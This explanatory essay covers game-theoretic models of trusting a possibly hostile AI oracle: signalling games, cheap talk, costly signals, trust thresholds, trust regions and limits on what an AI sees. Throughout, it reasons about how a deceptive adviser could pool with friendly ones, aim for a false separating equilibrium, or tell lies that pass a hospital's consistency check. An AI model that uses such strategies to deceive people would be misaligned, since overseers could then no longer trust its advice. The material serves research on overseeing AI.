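# When to trust a better-informed adviser: separating equilibria in oracle games

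## What is an oracle game, and what would it mean to trust the adviser?

An oracle game is a model of advice from someone whose motives are unknown. One player, the adviser (or oracle), has relevant information but can only send messages. The other player, the advisee, reads the messages and chooses what to do. A friendly adviser wants the advisee to do well and a hostile one wants the advisee to do badly, but the advisee cannot see which kind they face. Investors and heads of government often depend on better-informed people whose motives they have to guess. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers a way to work out when following such advice is rational.

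Economists call the general form a signalling game. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) traces the earliest work to Spence's model of education as a signal to employers and Zahavi's model of signals between animals. The oracle version grew out of a debate about artificial intelligence. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined an Oracle AI, a system that acts in the world only by answering questions, and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted system but would still be potentially dangerous. An answer can do harm when somebody acts on it, so confining a system to answers moves the risk to the person who decides whether to believe them. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) turned that person's problem into a game that people could build and play.

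### The rules

A single round runs as follows.

1. Chance picks the adviser's type. The adviser is friendly with probability *p*, called the prior, and both players know *p*.
2. Chance picks the state of the world, meaning the facts that decide which action is best. The adviser sees its own type and the state. The advisee sees neither.
3. The adviser sends a message.
4. The advisee acts, and both players collect their payoffs. In the plainest version a friendly adviser's payoff equals the advisee's, and a hostile adviser's payoff is the advisee's with the sign reversed.

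In Sobel's general model, "type" covers everything the sender privately knows, so a single variable includes both motive and facts. Oracle games are easier to follow if we separate the two, because an advisee can learn about one without learning about the other.

Suppose one of two medicines cures the patient, and each is equally likely to be the cure. The adviser is friendly with probability 0.7. A friendly adviser names the cure and a hostile one names the other medicine. A patient who takes the named medicine recovers with probability 0.7, compared with 0.5 for a patient who guesses. The patient therefore learns something about the state from the message, but nothing about the adviser's type, since each type names each medicine half the time. Only the result of the treatment reveals the type, and in a one-round game the patient gets that result too late to use it.

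In *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, Little (2023) describes a related case in which the type is competence instead of motive. An expert who cares only about looking competent reports on whether a policy will work. Competent experts report what they know, and incompetent ones guess, predicting success as often as policies of that kind succeed. The listener learns something about the policy from the report, but nothing about whether the expert is competent.

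Knowing the adviser's type can also leave the patient worse off. Suppose the patient knows the adviser is hostile. If the patient always took the opposite of what the adviser named, the adviser would foresee this and name the real cure, and a patient who foresaw that would go back to following the advice. In the only stable outcome, the message is unrelated to the truth. Lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) give the general result that when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, no equilibrium has informative messages. The patient who knows the type therefore gets 0.5, less than the patient who was unsure.

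### What counts as trust

From here on, trusting an adviser means acting on advice you cannot check, because you expect to do better by following it than by ignoring it.

When the advisee can check the advice, the adviser's motives are nearly irrelevant. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which the advisee picks the inputs of a mathematical function and receives the output as its payoff. If the advisee can easily compute the output for any inputs the adviser proposes, a hostile adviser can only waste a little time. If the advisee can compute it for only some inputs, a friendly adviser will probably look for the best proposal among those. The hard case is when the advisee can only roughly estimate how good a proposal is. Advice that looks decent is then likely to be either much better or much worse than it looks, depending on whether the adviser is friendly or hostile. Similarly,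 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, trust involves the risk that the other party will not come through, and a guarantee would remove the need for it.

The other half of the definition, about expecting to do better, is more contentious. It fits what philosophers call risk-assessment views, on which trusting people means judging the risk of relying on them to be low, whatever their motives. Critics object that this erases the difference between trust and mere reliance. People rely on alarm clocks, for example, and may be disappointed when one breaks, but they haven't been betrayed. Many of these critics hold that a trustworthy person must also have the right kind of motive, such as goodwill. By their standard, the patient who follows advice at odds of 0.7 is placing a bet rather than trusting the adviser. But deciding whether to follow the advice takes the same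 calculation whether we call it trust or a bet. Motive still matters to that calculation, because the advisee needs to estimate what the adviser's motive is likely to be.

### How behaviour changes belief

The tool for that estimate is Bayes' rule, which converts a prior belief and a piece of evidence into a new belief. Let *f* be the probability that a friendly adviser would behave in the way just observed, and *h* the probability that a hostile one would. The new probability that the adviser is friendly is

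*pf* / (*pf* + (1 − *p*)*h*).

Suppose a chess player has an adviser who is friendly with probability 0.4. A few moves into the game, the player can tell whether the adviser's first suggestion was sound. Friendly advisers always start with a sound suggestion, and hostile ones do so a third of the time. Out of 100 such games, 40 have a friendly adviser who starts with a sound suggestion, and 60 have a hostile adviser, who does the same in 20 of them. A sound first suggestion therefore comes from a friendly adviser in 40 out of 60 games, so a player who sees one should raise the probability that the adviser is friendly from 0.4 to two thirds. A player who sees a bad first suggestion should lower it to zero.

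The player's average belief over all 100 games is still 0.4, since it is two thirds in 60 games and zero in the other 40. As Little proves, the average belief after the message equals the belief before it in any equilibrium, so a hostile adviser cannot make a rational advisee more trusting on average. It can only shift trust from some occasions to others, though that may be all it needs if trust is high when the stakes are high.

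### Equilibrium: separating, pooling and in between

The calculation assumed that the player knew how often hostile advisers start well. In practice, a hostile adviser chooses how often to do so, taking into account how the player will react. Game theorists handle this mutual dependence with the idea of an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. The version for games with hidden types is the perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which Little states as three requirements. Each type of sender must send the message that serves it best, given how the receiver responds. The receiver must take the best action, given its beliefs. Those beliefs must follow from the senders' actual strategies by Bayes' rule, wherever the rule applies.

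Keeping the chess player's prior of 0.4, and friendly advisers who always start well, the hostile adviser's choice produces these cases:

| Hostile adviser starts with a sound suggestion | Belief in friendliness after a sound start | Name of the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | Separating |
| One time in three | 2/3 | Partially separating |
| Always | 0.4 | Pooling |

In a separating equilibrium, friendly and hostile advisers behave differently, so the advisee can infer an adviser's type from its behaviour. In a pooling equilibrium, both types behave alike and the advisee learns nothing about which one it faces. In a partially separating equilibrium, the hostile adviser copies the friendly one only some of the time, so good behaviour raises trust without proving that the adviser is friendly. Which of these equilibria can exist depends on the payoffs, especially what a hostile adviser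 gives up by helping at the start and what it can gain later from being believed.

The definition doesn't settle what the receiver should believe after a message that nobody sends in equilibrium, because Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero. As Sobel explains, the standard treatment lets the receiver believe anything in that case, provided that the response makes sense for some belief. Sobel constructs a job market in which all workers get the same amount of schooling because employers would assume that a worker with any other amount was one of the least skilled. No worker chooses a different amount, so employers never see evidence against this belief. Most signalling games have many equilibria because beliefs after unsent messages are so loosely restricted. Finding a separating equilibrium therefore shows that an adviser's behaviour *could* reveal its type, but not that it will.

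### Why "I am friendly" carries no information

A friendly adviser could simply announce its type. This would be cheap talk, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defined as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable communication.

Announcing "I am friendly" cannot separate friendly advisers from hostile ones. Suppose only friendly advisers said it, and the advisee followed those who did and ignored the rest. A hostile adviser would then do better by saying it too, because the advisee would follow it into a bad decision and there is no penalty for lying. The separation is therefore not an equilibrium. Once both types make the announcement, *f* and *h* in the formula are both 1, and a prior of 0.4 stays at 0.4.

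Talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, compare two versions of a hiring problem. A company called Rayco wants to put Sally in a demanding job if her ability is high and in an undemanding one if it is low, and it considers the two equally likely. In the first version, Sally's preferences match the company's. With high ability she gets a payoff of 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the other, and with low ability she gets 0 from the demanding job and 1 from the other. She tells Rayco her true ability, and Rayco can believe her. In the second version, the demanding job pays more, so Sally gets 2 from it even when her ability is low, while the other payoffs are unchanged. She would now claim high ability whatever the truth, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim.

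A hostile adviser is in the position of low-ability Sally in the second version. The two types of adviser want the advisee to take opposite actions, but they want the advisee to hold the same opinion of them, so the announcement is uninformative. Little proves a general theorem that if a sender cares only about pushing the receiver's action in one direction, no equilibrium contains a persuasive message. Every type would send such a message, and a message that every type sends does not change the receiver's belief.

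More eloquence doesn't help either. Miller and colleagues observe that a hostile oracle can say anything a friendly one can, whether it is a declaration, a promise or an explanation. Advice about the state can still be useful. In the medicine example, the adviser's words were also cheap talk, but the patient was right to follow them because there was a 0.7 probability that the adviser wanted a cure.

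Every cheap-talk game, even one where talk could be useful, has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores all messages and the sender, having no reason to do otherwise, sends messages unrelated to the truth. Farrell and Rabin find this absurd where interests agree. They argue that people start from the ordinary meaning of words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Either type of speaker would have the same reason for wanting the receiver to believe "I am friendly".

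### Costly signals and Scaevola's hand

If words cannot separate the types, a costly signal might. This is an act that is harder or more expensive for one type than for another. In Spence's example, able workers find education easier than less able ones, so employers can treat a degree as evidence of ability even if the worker learned nothing useful while earning it.

An act separates friendly advisers from hostile ones if only the friendly ones gain by performing it. Suppose that winning the advisee's trust is worth 10 to either type, and that some act lowers a friendly adviser's payoff by 4 and a hostile adviser's by 15. The friendly adviser gains 6 by performing the act, while the hostile adviser would lose 5 by copying it. If the act lowers the hostile adviser's payoff by only 8, that adviser gains 2 by copying, and the advisee can no longer use the act to tell the types apart. In Little's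 version of the model, the value of being believed has to lie between the two types' losses from the act. He also shows that a pooling equilibrium exists alongside the separating one, since the advisee doesn't have to read the act as a signal.

Miller and colleagues introduce the idea with a Roman story that they say may be apocryphal. In 508 BC, an army was besieging Rome. A citizen named Scaevola tried to assassinate the enemy king, but the king's men captured him. Scaevola told the king to go home, because Rome would keep sending assassins until one succeeded. The king had good reason to doubt this, since any such assassin could expect to die, probably under torture, and few cities have many people willing to do that. Scaevola then put his right hand into a fire and let it burn without showing pain. The king released him and offered Rome peace.

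Scaevola's threat was cheap talk, since he would have made it even if Rome had no more volunteers. Holding his hand in the fire was different because an ordinary man could not have done it. That ability was probably the main evidence, and the sacrifice may have mattered less than one would think, since he expected to be killed anyway and so gave up little by losing a hand. The king also had to infer from one Roman what the rest were like, and the fire was weaker evidence for that, since a city might send its bravest man first.

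Miller and colleagues draw from the story a test for any separating act, which is that the other type *would not* or *could not* do the same. A friendly oracle therefore has to search for advice that the advisee believes a hostile one would not or could not give, and they work through this problem in small games about prizes behind doors. A hostile oracle aims for pooling or, preferably, for what they call a false separating equilibrium, in which the advisee is wrongly convinced that the oracle is friendly. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium cannot contain that outcome, because beliefs there have to match the strategies that the players really use. An advisee that is two thirds sure the oracle is friendly can still turn out to be wrong in such an equilibrium, but one that is certain and wrong must have misjudged what a hostile adviser is willing or able to do. An advisee can easily make that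 mistake when the adviser is far more capable than it is.

### The chess proposal

Chess suits the problem because machines have played it better than people for decades. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and in 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, knowing only the rules. A player can also partly judge chess advice, which makes chess a hard middle case between advice one can verify and advice one can't check at all.

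Miller and colleagues propose to train four programs by AlphaZero's method. Two of them, the advisee and its opponent, play a game against each other. The other two are oracles, one friendly and one hostile ("anti-aligned" in the paper), and both have more computing power than the advisee. At the start of each game, the advisee is randomly assigned one of the oracles and knows the odds but not the result. Before every move, the oracle sends a message that may suggest one move, several moves, or moves with reasons. Miller and colleagues ask readers to imagine a version in which a hostile oracle is likely enough that always ignoring the advice beats always following it, so the advisee benefits only if it follows the advice selectively. Once the oracles exist, people could take the advisee's place. The paper reports no games, but researchers later played versions of the proposed game.

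The advisee and the opponent should be equally strong without an oracle, so that any extra wins come from the advice. Using copies of one trained program for both players would probably not achieve this, because training with oracles is likely to change how the advisee plays on its own. The experimenters would therefore test the two without oracles and adjust their computing power until they match. The opponent should also be trained without information about the oracles. An opponent whose play accounted for the advice would complicate the game and make it a poor model of how people are likely to use a powerful oracle at first, which is to ask about the natural world.

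Another rule lets the experimenters see whether the advisee is listening. The advisee picks a move before hearing the advice, and afterwards may only keep that move or switch to one the oracle proposed. Each switch therefore records the advisee following advice. Without the first pick, the experimenters couldn't tell whether an advisee that played the oracle's move had followed the advice or found the move alone.

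Miller and colleagues most want to know the prior probability of a friendly oracle below which the advisee stops listening. They would count a cut-off of 40% as worse news for the safe use of powerful oracles than one of 20%, since a lower cut-off means that the advisee can still get something useful from an oracle that is probably an enemy.

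## When is advice worth following if the adviser may be hostile?

Miller and colleagues leave the cut-off in chess to be found by experiment, but they also describe a simpler game where arithmetic gives the cut-off. A prize lies behind one of *N* doors. The adviser knows which one, but the advisee doesn't and may open only one door. Even an advisee who can't judge the advice should follow it whenever the prior probability that the adviser is friendly is above 1/*N*.

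Suppose a friendly adviser names the prize door and a hostile one names each of the wrong doors equally often. The named door then holds the prize with probability *p*, and each of the others holds it with probability (1 − *p*)/(*N* − 1). The named door is the best choice exactly when *p* is greater than 1/*N*. With ten doors and a prior of 0.2 that the adviser is friendly, the adviser is probably hostile, but the named door still has a 20% chance of holding the prize, while every other door has a chance of about 9%.

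A hostile adviser has reason to spread its lies evenly. If it always named the door just to the right of the prize, the advisee could open the door just to the left of the named one and win 80% of the time. Spreading the lies evenly limits the advisee to 20%, which the advisee can always get by following the advice, so neither can do better.

The number of doors matters because a lie about ten doors rules out only one of them, while a lie about two reveals where the prize is. With two doors, the cut-off therefore rises to one half. The medicine example had two options and a prior of 0.7, which is above that cut-off, so the patient was right to follow the advice.

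### The trust threshold

The trust threshold is the lowest probability of friendliness at which following advice beats ignoring it. Suppose the advisee can only follow the advice or ignore it. Let *g* be their gain from following a friend and *l* their loss from following an enemy, both compared with deciding alone. If the adviser is friendly with probability *p*, following is better when *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*l*, so the threshold is *l*/(*g* + *l*). In the door game, a friend raises the chance of winning from 1/*N* to 1 and an enemy lowers it to 0, so *g* is 1 − 1/*N*, *l* is 1/*N*, and the threshold is 1/*N*.

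The low threshold in the door game also depends on how little the advisee has to lose. In a version with ten bottles instead of doors, one bottle holds a cure, one holds poison and eight hold water, and the patient can refuse to drink. If the poison is as bad as the cure is good, the threshold is 0.5. If the poison is nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.9 even though there are still ten bottles, because a hostile adviser can do more harm.

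A chess player in a nearly lost position has little to lose by following advice from a possible enemy. Suppose the player has a 2% chance of saving the game alone and a 30% chance with a friend's help. An enemy can only take away the 2%, so the player should listen to any adviser who is friendly with a probability above about 7%. In an even position, with a 50% chance alone and 95% with help, the threshold would be about 53%.

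Miller and colleagues regard such desperate positions as a nuisance, because an advisee with nothing to lose follows advice blindly and so teaches an experimenter nothing about how to judge advice. They suggest recording the advisee's estimate of its winning chances and checking how it relates to whether the advice changes its move. Another option is a version of go in which the advisee tries to maximise its final score, because a bad position can then always get much worse.

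### Below the threshold

When the prior probability that the adviser is friendly is below 1/*N*, a hostile adviser must sometimes tell the truth. If it always lied, the advisee could profit by avoiding the named door. Suppose there are ten doors and the prior is 0.04. In 100 games, the 4 friendly advisers name the prize door. If the 96 hostile advisers also name it in 6 of their games, the named door holds the prize in 10 of the 100 games, as often as a door picked at random, so the message is worthless to the advisee.

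When the prior is zero, the adviser is a known enemy and its cheap talk carries no information, as in the medicine example. Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2026) prove in *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* that this still holds when the sender can publicly commit to a rule for what it will say in each state. Economists call this setting Bayesian persuasion, and such commitments often let a sender persuade people whom cheap talk would not. They make no difference when payoffs are exactly opposed, because the receiver can always ignore the message, so information can only help the receiver and therefore hurt the sender. If the two share the same payoffs, the sender does best by revealing everything. An adviser whose aim is known and only partly opposed falls in between. In one model of guessing a string of bits, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) show in *Quantifying Theoretical AI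 Alignment Guarantees* that such a sender can raise the receiver's payoff to at most one and a half times what the receiver would get alone.

### How far to believe a report

In the door game, the advisee either follows the advice or doesn't, but much real advice comes in degrees. A radiologist's software might put the chance of cancer at 60% or 99%, and a doctor who partly trusts it could act on the moderate figure and discount the extreme one. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) work out when that is the right policy.

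In their model the adviser sees some evidence about the state of the world and forms a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state. A friendly adviser reports this belief truthfully. A hostile one can report anything. The advisee, who may have some private information too, needs a rule that says what to do after each possible report. Dworczak and Smolin score a rule as

*p* × (average payoff if the reports are true) + (1 − *p*) × (average payoff if the reports are the most damaging ones possible against that rule)

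and look for the rule with the highest score. They don't claim that a misaligned AI system would in fact be malicious. The advisee assumes the worst because they can't rule out any particular output.

Dworczak and Smolin prove that every best rule amounts to choosing a "trust region", a set of beliefs without gaps. If the report falls inside the region, the advisee takes it at face value and combines it with their own information by Bayes' rule. If it falls outside, they act on the closest belief on the region's boundary instead. The distance between two beliefs is the payoff the advisee would lose by acting on one when the other was correct.

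A larger region of trusted reports lets the advisee use more of what a friendly adviser knows, but it also lets a hostile adviser mislead them further. The hostile adviser always picks the trusted report furthest from the truth, so its reports lie only on the boundary of the region. Reports in the interior therefore add no risk, and the advisee can accept them as they stand.

The simplest case has two states, so that the question is whether some statement is true. Suppose the advisee starts at 50%, a friendly adviser's honest probability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the advisee wants an estimate with the smallest squared error. A formula that Dworczak and Smolin give for symmetric problems then yields these regions:

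| Prior that the adviser is friendly | Reports taken at face value |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | None; the advisee stays at 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 |

Even an adviser who is 99% likely to be friendly can't raise this advisee's confidence above 92%, because a friendly adviser seldom has grounds for near certainty and a hostile one would constantly claim to be nearly certain if that persuaded the advisee.

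The advisee ignores the adviser if the prior probability that the adviser is friendly is one half or less. Dworczak and Smolin prove this for all two-state problems in which every improvement in information has some value to the advisee. Above one half, the region in which the advisee follows the advice widens steadily with the prior, and it covers every case only when the prior is 1.

The region need not be centred on the advisee's starting belief. If errors do more harm when the statement is true, it shifts towards higher probabilities. In radiology, a missed cancer is usually worse than a false alarm. A doctor with those priorities already leans towards treating, so an alarming report changes their decision less than a reassuring one. They can therefore accept a wider range of alarming reports than reassuring ones at face value. For a report beyond either limit, Dworczak and Smolin suggest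 seeking corroboration, such as a further test or a second reader, before treating the matter as settled.

### Why the advisee needs no commitment

Treating a report of "95%" as "67%" seems to be a rule the advisee would have to force themselves to follow. If hostile advisers always exaggerated to exactly 100%, a report of 95% could only come from a friend, and the advisee would want to drop the rule and believe it. Many results in game theory require a player to make a binding commitment for this reason.

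Dworczak and Smolin show that the hostile adviser has a strategy that does as much damage as possible and also makes this rule the advisee's best response to every report. In the example with a prior of 0.8, 800 of every 1,000 advisers are friendly, and about 261 of those honestly report beliefs above 0.67, which average 0.84. Of the 200 hostile advisers, about 100 privately believe that the statement is probably false, with an average belief of 0.25, and exaggerate upwards. The average belief across all 361 advisers who report more than 0.67 is 0.67, so a Bayesian advisee would arrive at the figure that the rule prescribes.

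This has to hold for each report separately as well as on average, so hostile advisers make the more extreme false claims more often. They never make a moderate claim, so in this equilibrium a moderate report also shows that its sender is friendly.

The result gives a way to check that a proposed rule is the best available. One can look for a strategy for the hostile adviser that does the most damage against the rule and to which the rule is the best reply. If such a strategy exists, no other rule offers a better guarantee, and knowing the adviser's strategy in advance would not improve the guarantee.

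### How unlikely can friendliness be?

The two-state threshold of one half is much higher than the door game's 1/*N*. Dworczak and Smolin connect the two through "minimal viable alignment". This is the highest prior probability of a friendly adviser at which a hostile one can still cancel out the friendly one's reports, so that no message changes the advisee's belief about the state. Above this threshold, advice has some value in any decision where all information is useful. They prove that the threshold always lies between 1/*N* and 1/2, where *N* is the number of states.

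The door game shows where 1/*N* comes from. To jam the messages, the hostile adviser has to make the advisee hear "door 3" equally often wherever the prize is. When the prize is behind door 3, the advisee hears "door 3" at least a fraction *p* of the time, because that is what a friendly adviser says. The same is true of every other door, so each of the *N* messages must have a frequency of at least *p*. Since the frequencies add up to 1, *p* can be at most 1/*N*. The upper limit is one half because, once *p* exceeds it, there are too few hostile messages to cancel the information in the friendly ones.

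Where the minimum falls within that range depends on what the adviser can know. If the adviser's evidence can take *K* forms, and the beliefs they lead to are linearly independent (none is a combination of the others), the minimum is exactly 1/*K*. An adviser who knows which of ten doors hides the prize has ten such forms, so the minimum is 0.1. An adviser who has only seen the result of a yes-or-no test has two, so the minimum is 0.5 however many states there are. The minimum is also 0.5 in symmetric problems where each belief the adviser might hold has an exact opposite, because a hostile adviser can always report the opposite. The minimum is lower in the ten-door problem because the belief that the prize is behind a particular door has no exact opposite to report.

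The low end of this range requires a decision with many options, an adviser with detailed knowledge and stakes of the right kind. Under those conditions, Dworczak and Smolin are mathematically right that advice can be valuable "even when alignment is very unlikely". The example with bottles of water and poison had as many options as the one with doors, but its threshold was at least five times as high.

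### Two actions

Many important decisions come down to yes or no. For an advisee with two actions and no private information, Dworczak and Smolin find a simple formula. Compare one action with the other across everything the adviser might know. Let *G* be the average gain from the cases in which it is better and *L* the average loss from the cases in which it is worse, with each case weighted by its probability. The trust threshold is

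max(*L*, *G*) / (*L* + *G*).

Suppose a company is considering whether to buy a smaller one. Half the time the purchase would gain 6, and half the time it would lose 2, so *G* is 3 and *L* is 1. A company that buys without advice makes 2 on average. It makes 3 on average if it follows a friendly adviser, who recommends only good purchases, and loses 1 if it follows a hostile adviser, who recommends only bad ones. Following the adviser is therefore worth 3*p* − (1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 1, which is more than the 2 from buying without advice only when *p* is above 0.75.

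A 70% chance that the adviser is friendly is too low for the company, though it was enough for the patient choosing between two medicines. The company's default is already good, so a friendly adviser can add only 1 to its value, while a hostile one can take away 3. When the gains and losses are equal, the default is worth nothing and the threshold for following advice drops to 0.5. It can't go lower, however many states there are, because two actions are too few to make use of the adviser's detailed knowledge.

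The company also has no middle course like the one the trust region offered. Except at the threshold, it should either follow all of the advice or ignore all of it. Following it half the time would give a payoff halfway between those of the two options, and so lower than the better one.

### Limiting what the adviser sees

Discounting a report protects the advisee after the adviser has spoken. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider protecting the advisee earlier, by restricting what a possibly hostile AI sees. In their main example, a hospital decides which patients to treat. Its payoff is 1 for treating a patient who needs it, -1 for treating one who doesn't, and 0 for leaving a patient untreated. The hospital knows what share of its patients need treatment. It can give the AI another attribute of the patients, such as diet, and ask how that attribute relates to need. The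 AI can lie, but its answer must be consistent with that share.

A hostile AI can pass that check and still give harmful advice. Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and the attribute divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group consists of exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI reports this, and the hospital gains 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the facts are the same, but the AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the lie passes the check. The hospital treats the larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient.

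The hospital can reduce the damage by showing the AI less. Suppose the hospital knows that 25% of patients need treatment, and the attribute separates only 1% of patients from the other 99%. A hostile AI can then get at most 1% of patients wrongly treated. To get the other 99% treated, it would have to report that at least half of them need treatment, which contradicts the 25% figure. The restriction also limits a friendly AI, which can only help the same 1%.

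Fudenberg and Liang weigh the best case against the worst, and one can read their weights as the probabilities that the AI is friendly or hostile. If less than a third or more than two thirds of a group need treatment, the hospital should show the AI nothing when the probability that it is friendly is below one half. When that probability is higher, the hospital should provide an attribute that would let a friendly AI pick out exactly the patients who need treatment. More evenly balanced groups have an intermediate option, because they give a hostile AI more ways to lie. With 40% in need, the hospital should show nothing when the probability of a friendly AI is below one half, provide the full attribute when it is above two thirds, and in between provide an attribute that separates slightly less than a fifth of the patients from the rest.

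For the hospital with 25% in need, *Robust Trust* gives a trust threshold of 0.75 if the adviser knows each patient's condition and can say anything, because *G* is 0.25 and *L* is 0.75. Fudenberg and Liang's threshold for the same patients and payoffs is 0.5. Theirs is lower because the hospital checks the advice against the share of patients it knows to be in need. A hostile adviser in *Robust Trust* could recommend treatment for all of the 75% who don't need it, but in *Friend or Foe* it can get only 25% treated, because a larger number would conflict with what the hospital knows. Holding the adviser to one known overall statistic therefore makes up for a large amount of doubt about the adviser's motives.

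The revised *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) turns that check into a direct limit. The hospital fixes how many patients in each group will get treatment and limits how informative the AI's inputs can be, and the AI chooses which patients to treat. A cautious hospital relies on the AI only in groups where about half the patients would benefit, while one that accepts more risk also relies on it in groups with clearer odds. This order fits the two-action formula, since the hospital's own default is worth least where the odds are even. The best limits on inputs depend on what the inputs could prove. In a group where treatment seldom helps, the hospital should allow inputs that could prove that a patient would benefit, but it may want to restrict inputs that could prove that a patient would not.

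### Handing over the decision

Someone who follows advice without checking it has in effect let the adviser decide. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines when it is rational to hand decisions to a party whose aims differ from one's own, though not necessarily in a hostile way. The answer depends on how many kinds of decision one hands over.

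A person would be willing to delegate every decision in a rich set to an agent only if the two were almost perfectly aligned. If the person learned exactly what the agent believes and wants, then whenever they preferred one act to another, the agent would have to prefer it too. Otherwise, the agent would get the choice between those two acts wrong, and that choice is one of the decisions being delegated. Sharing the same values isn't enough, because the person would also have to defer to the agent's expectations about everything that bears on the choices.

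Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed and get 0. On her own, she opens it every time and makes 2 on average. Bob knows more because he sees one of the two values that are *not* in the box. If he shared Alice's aims, his choices would earn her about 2.33. But Bob values opening the box at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability, and she doesn't know which. His choices earn her about 1.92 on average, so she should decide for herself. If Bob's information were slightly better or his aims slightly closer to hers, she should delegate to him.

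An agent may also have access to better options, which Herrmann and colleagues call reach. Suppose Alice faces one of three boxes at random, with average contents of 2, 0 and −1.67. She makes about 0.67 on average by opening only those that don't lose money on average. Bob has the same values and beliefs but faces one of five boxes, the same three plus two worth 2.5 and 5, so he makes 1.9 on average. Alice should delegate to him even if he charges a fee of 1. She should delegate even to an enemy if the worst option he could choose is better for her than the best one she has. The player in the nearly lost chess game is close to that situation.

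### What the thresholds depend on

These results give thresholds anywhere from zero to almost one, mostly because they make different assumptions about what a bad adviser does. *Robust Trust* and *Friend or Foe* assume the worst about its behavior. Fudenberg and Liang's hospital also assumes the worst about the facts. It doesn't know how the attribute relates to need, so it has to consider the relationship that a hostile AI could exploit most. Herrmann and colleagues instead have Alice assign probabilities to Bob's possible aims and average over them.

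The threshold for following advice falls if the enemy is replaced with an adviser who merely guesses. In the door game, a guesser names the prize door one time in *N*, as often as the advisee would alone, so following the advice does no harm and the threshold drops from 1/*N* to zero. For the company deciding whether to buy, an adviser who randomly recommends buying half the time leaves it with an average of 1 instead of −1, and the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.5. Someone who thinks a misaligned AI would mostly be unhelpful, rather than out to do harm, should be more willing to follow its advice than the worst-case results imply. The worst case is still a sensible assumption if the stakes are high and the adviser is too capable for the advisee to predict.

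The assumption that the advisee knows the prior is harder to defend. Dworczak and Smolin's advisee knows exactly how likely the adviser is to be hostile, despite having no idea what a hostile adviser would say. A new kind of adviser, such as a powerful AI system, may have no track record from which to estimate the prior. If the company believes the prior is 0.8 when it is really 0.6, it will follow the advice and make 1.4 on average instead of 2.

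An advisee could be as cautious about the prior as about the adviser's behaviour. For any rule, true reports give a payoff at least as high as the most damaging ones, so the score never rises as *p* falls. An advisee who knows only a range for *p* and wants the best guarantee must therefore use the lowest value in that range. With ten doors and a range from 0.05 to 0.4, they would ignore the advice, even though most of the range is above the threshold. If they can't rule out zero, they should treat the adviser as a known enemy unless its behaviour gives evidence that it is friendly.

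## How can a friendly adviser prove that it is friendly?

A friendly adviser proves its type by doing something that a hostile one would not or could not copy. Economists write this requirement as two incentive constraints, one for each type. Suppose that being trusted is worth *v* to a friendly adviser and *V* to a hostile one, and that some act costs the friendly adviser *c* and the hostile one *C*. The act can separate them if

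- *v* ≥ *c*, so that the friendly adviser is willing to perform it, and
- *C* ≥ *V*, so that the hostile adviser gains nothing by copying it.

An act that a hostile adviser could not perform effectively has an infinite *C*, so it proves that the adviser is friendly no matter how valuable trust is. For any other act, the advisee has to estimate both *C* and how much a hostile adviser wants to be trusted.

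Separation also needs a type that wants to be recognised. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) examines a game in which the sender wants to mislead the receiver about its type and the receiver wants to guess that type correctly. The game has no separating equilibrium, even though the receiver also gets some evidence about the sender. An oracle game is more promising because a friendly adviser wants the advisee to know that it is friendly.

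### The two-door game

Miller and colleagues describe a game in which good advice proves that the adviser is friendly. The advisee opens two doors, one after the other, and keeps whatever is behind them. One door hides a great prize, another hides a small one, and the rest hide nothing. The adviser knows what is behind each door and suggests one before each choice.

The paper gives no amounts, so the figures here are only an illustration. Let there be ten doors and prizes of 100 and 10. Suppose the advisee opens the first door that the adviser suggests, follows the second suggestion if the first led to the great prize, and otherwise picks one of the nine remaining doors at random. A hostile adviser wants the advisee's total to be as low as possible, and it has these options:

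| What the hostile adviser suggests first | Advisee gets from first door | Advisee expects from second door | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The great prize | 100 | 0, because the trusted adviser now names an empty door | 100 |
| The small prize | 10 | 100/9, about 11 | About 21 |
| An empty door | 0 | 110/9, about 12 | About 12 |

The hostile adviser does best by suggesting an empty door, even though this reveals that it is hostile. To be trusted, it would have to give the advisee 100 in the first round, and this would save it only about 12 in the second. The friendly adviser suggests the great prize and then the small one, for a total of 110. An advisee who finds the great prize can therefore be certain that the adviser is friendly.

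The advisee still has to follow the first suggestion without proof. The best alternative is to avoid the suggested door in both rounds. If the adviser is friendly, following the suggestion brings 110 and avoiding the door brings about 2. If the adviser is hostile, following brings about 12 and avoiding brings about 24. Following a friend therefore gains about 108, and following an enemy loses about 12. The trust threshold is 12/120, or roughly 0.10, almost the same as in the game with ten doors and one prize. Below the threshold, the advisee would avoid the suggested door, and a friendly adviser would have no way to prove itself.

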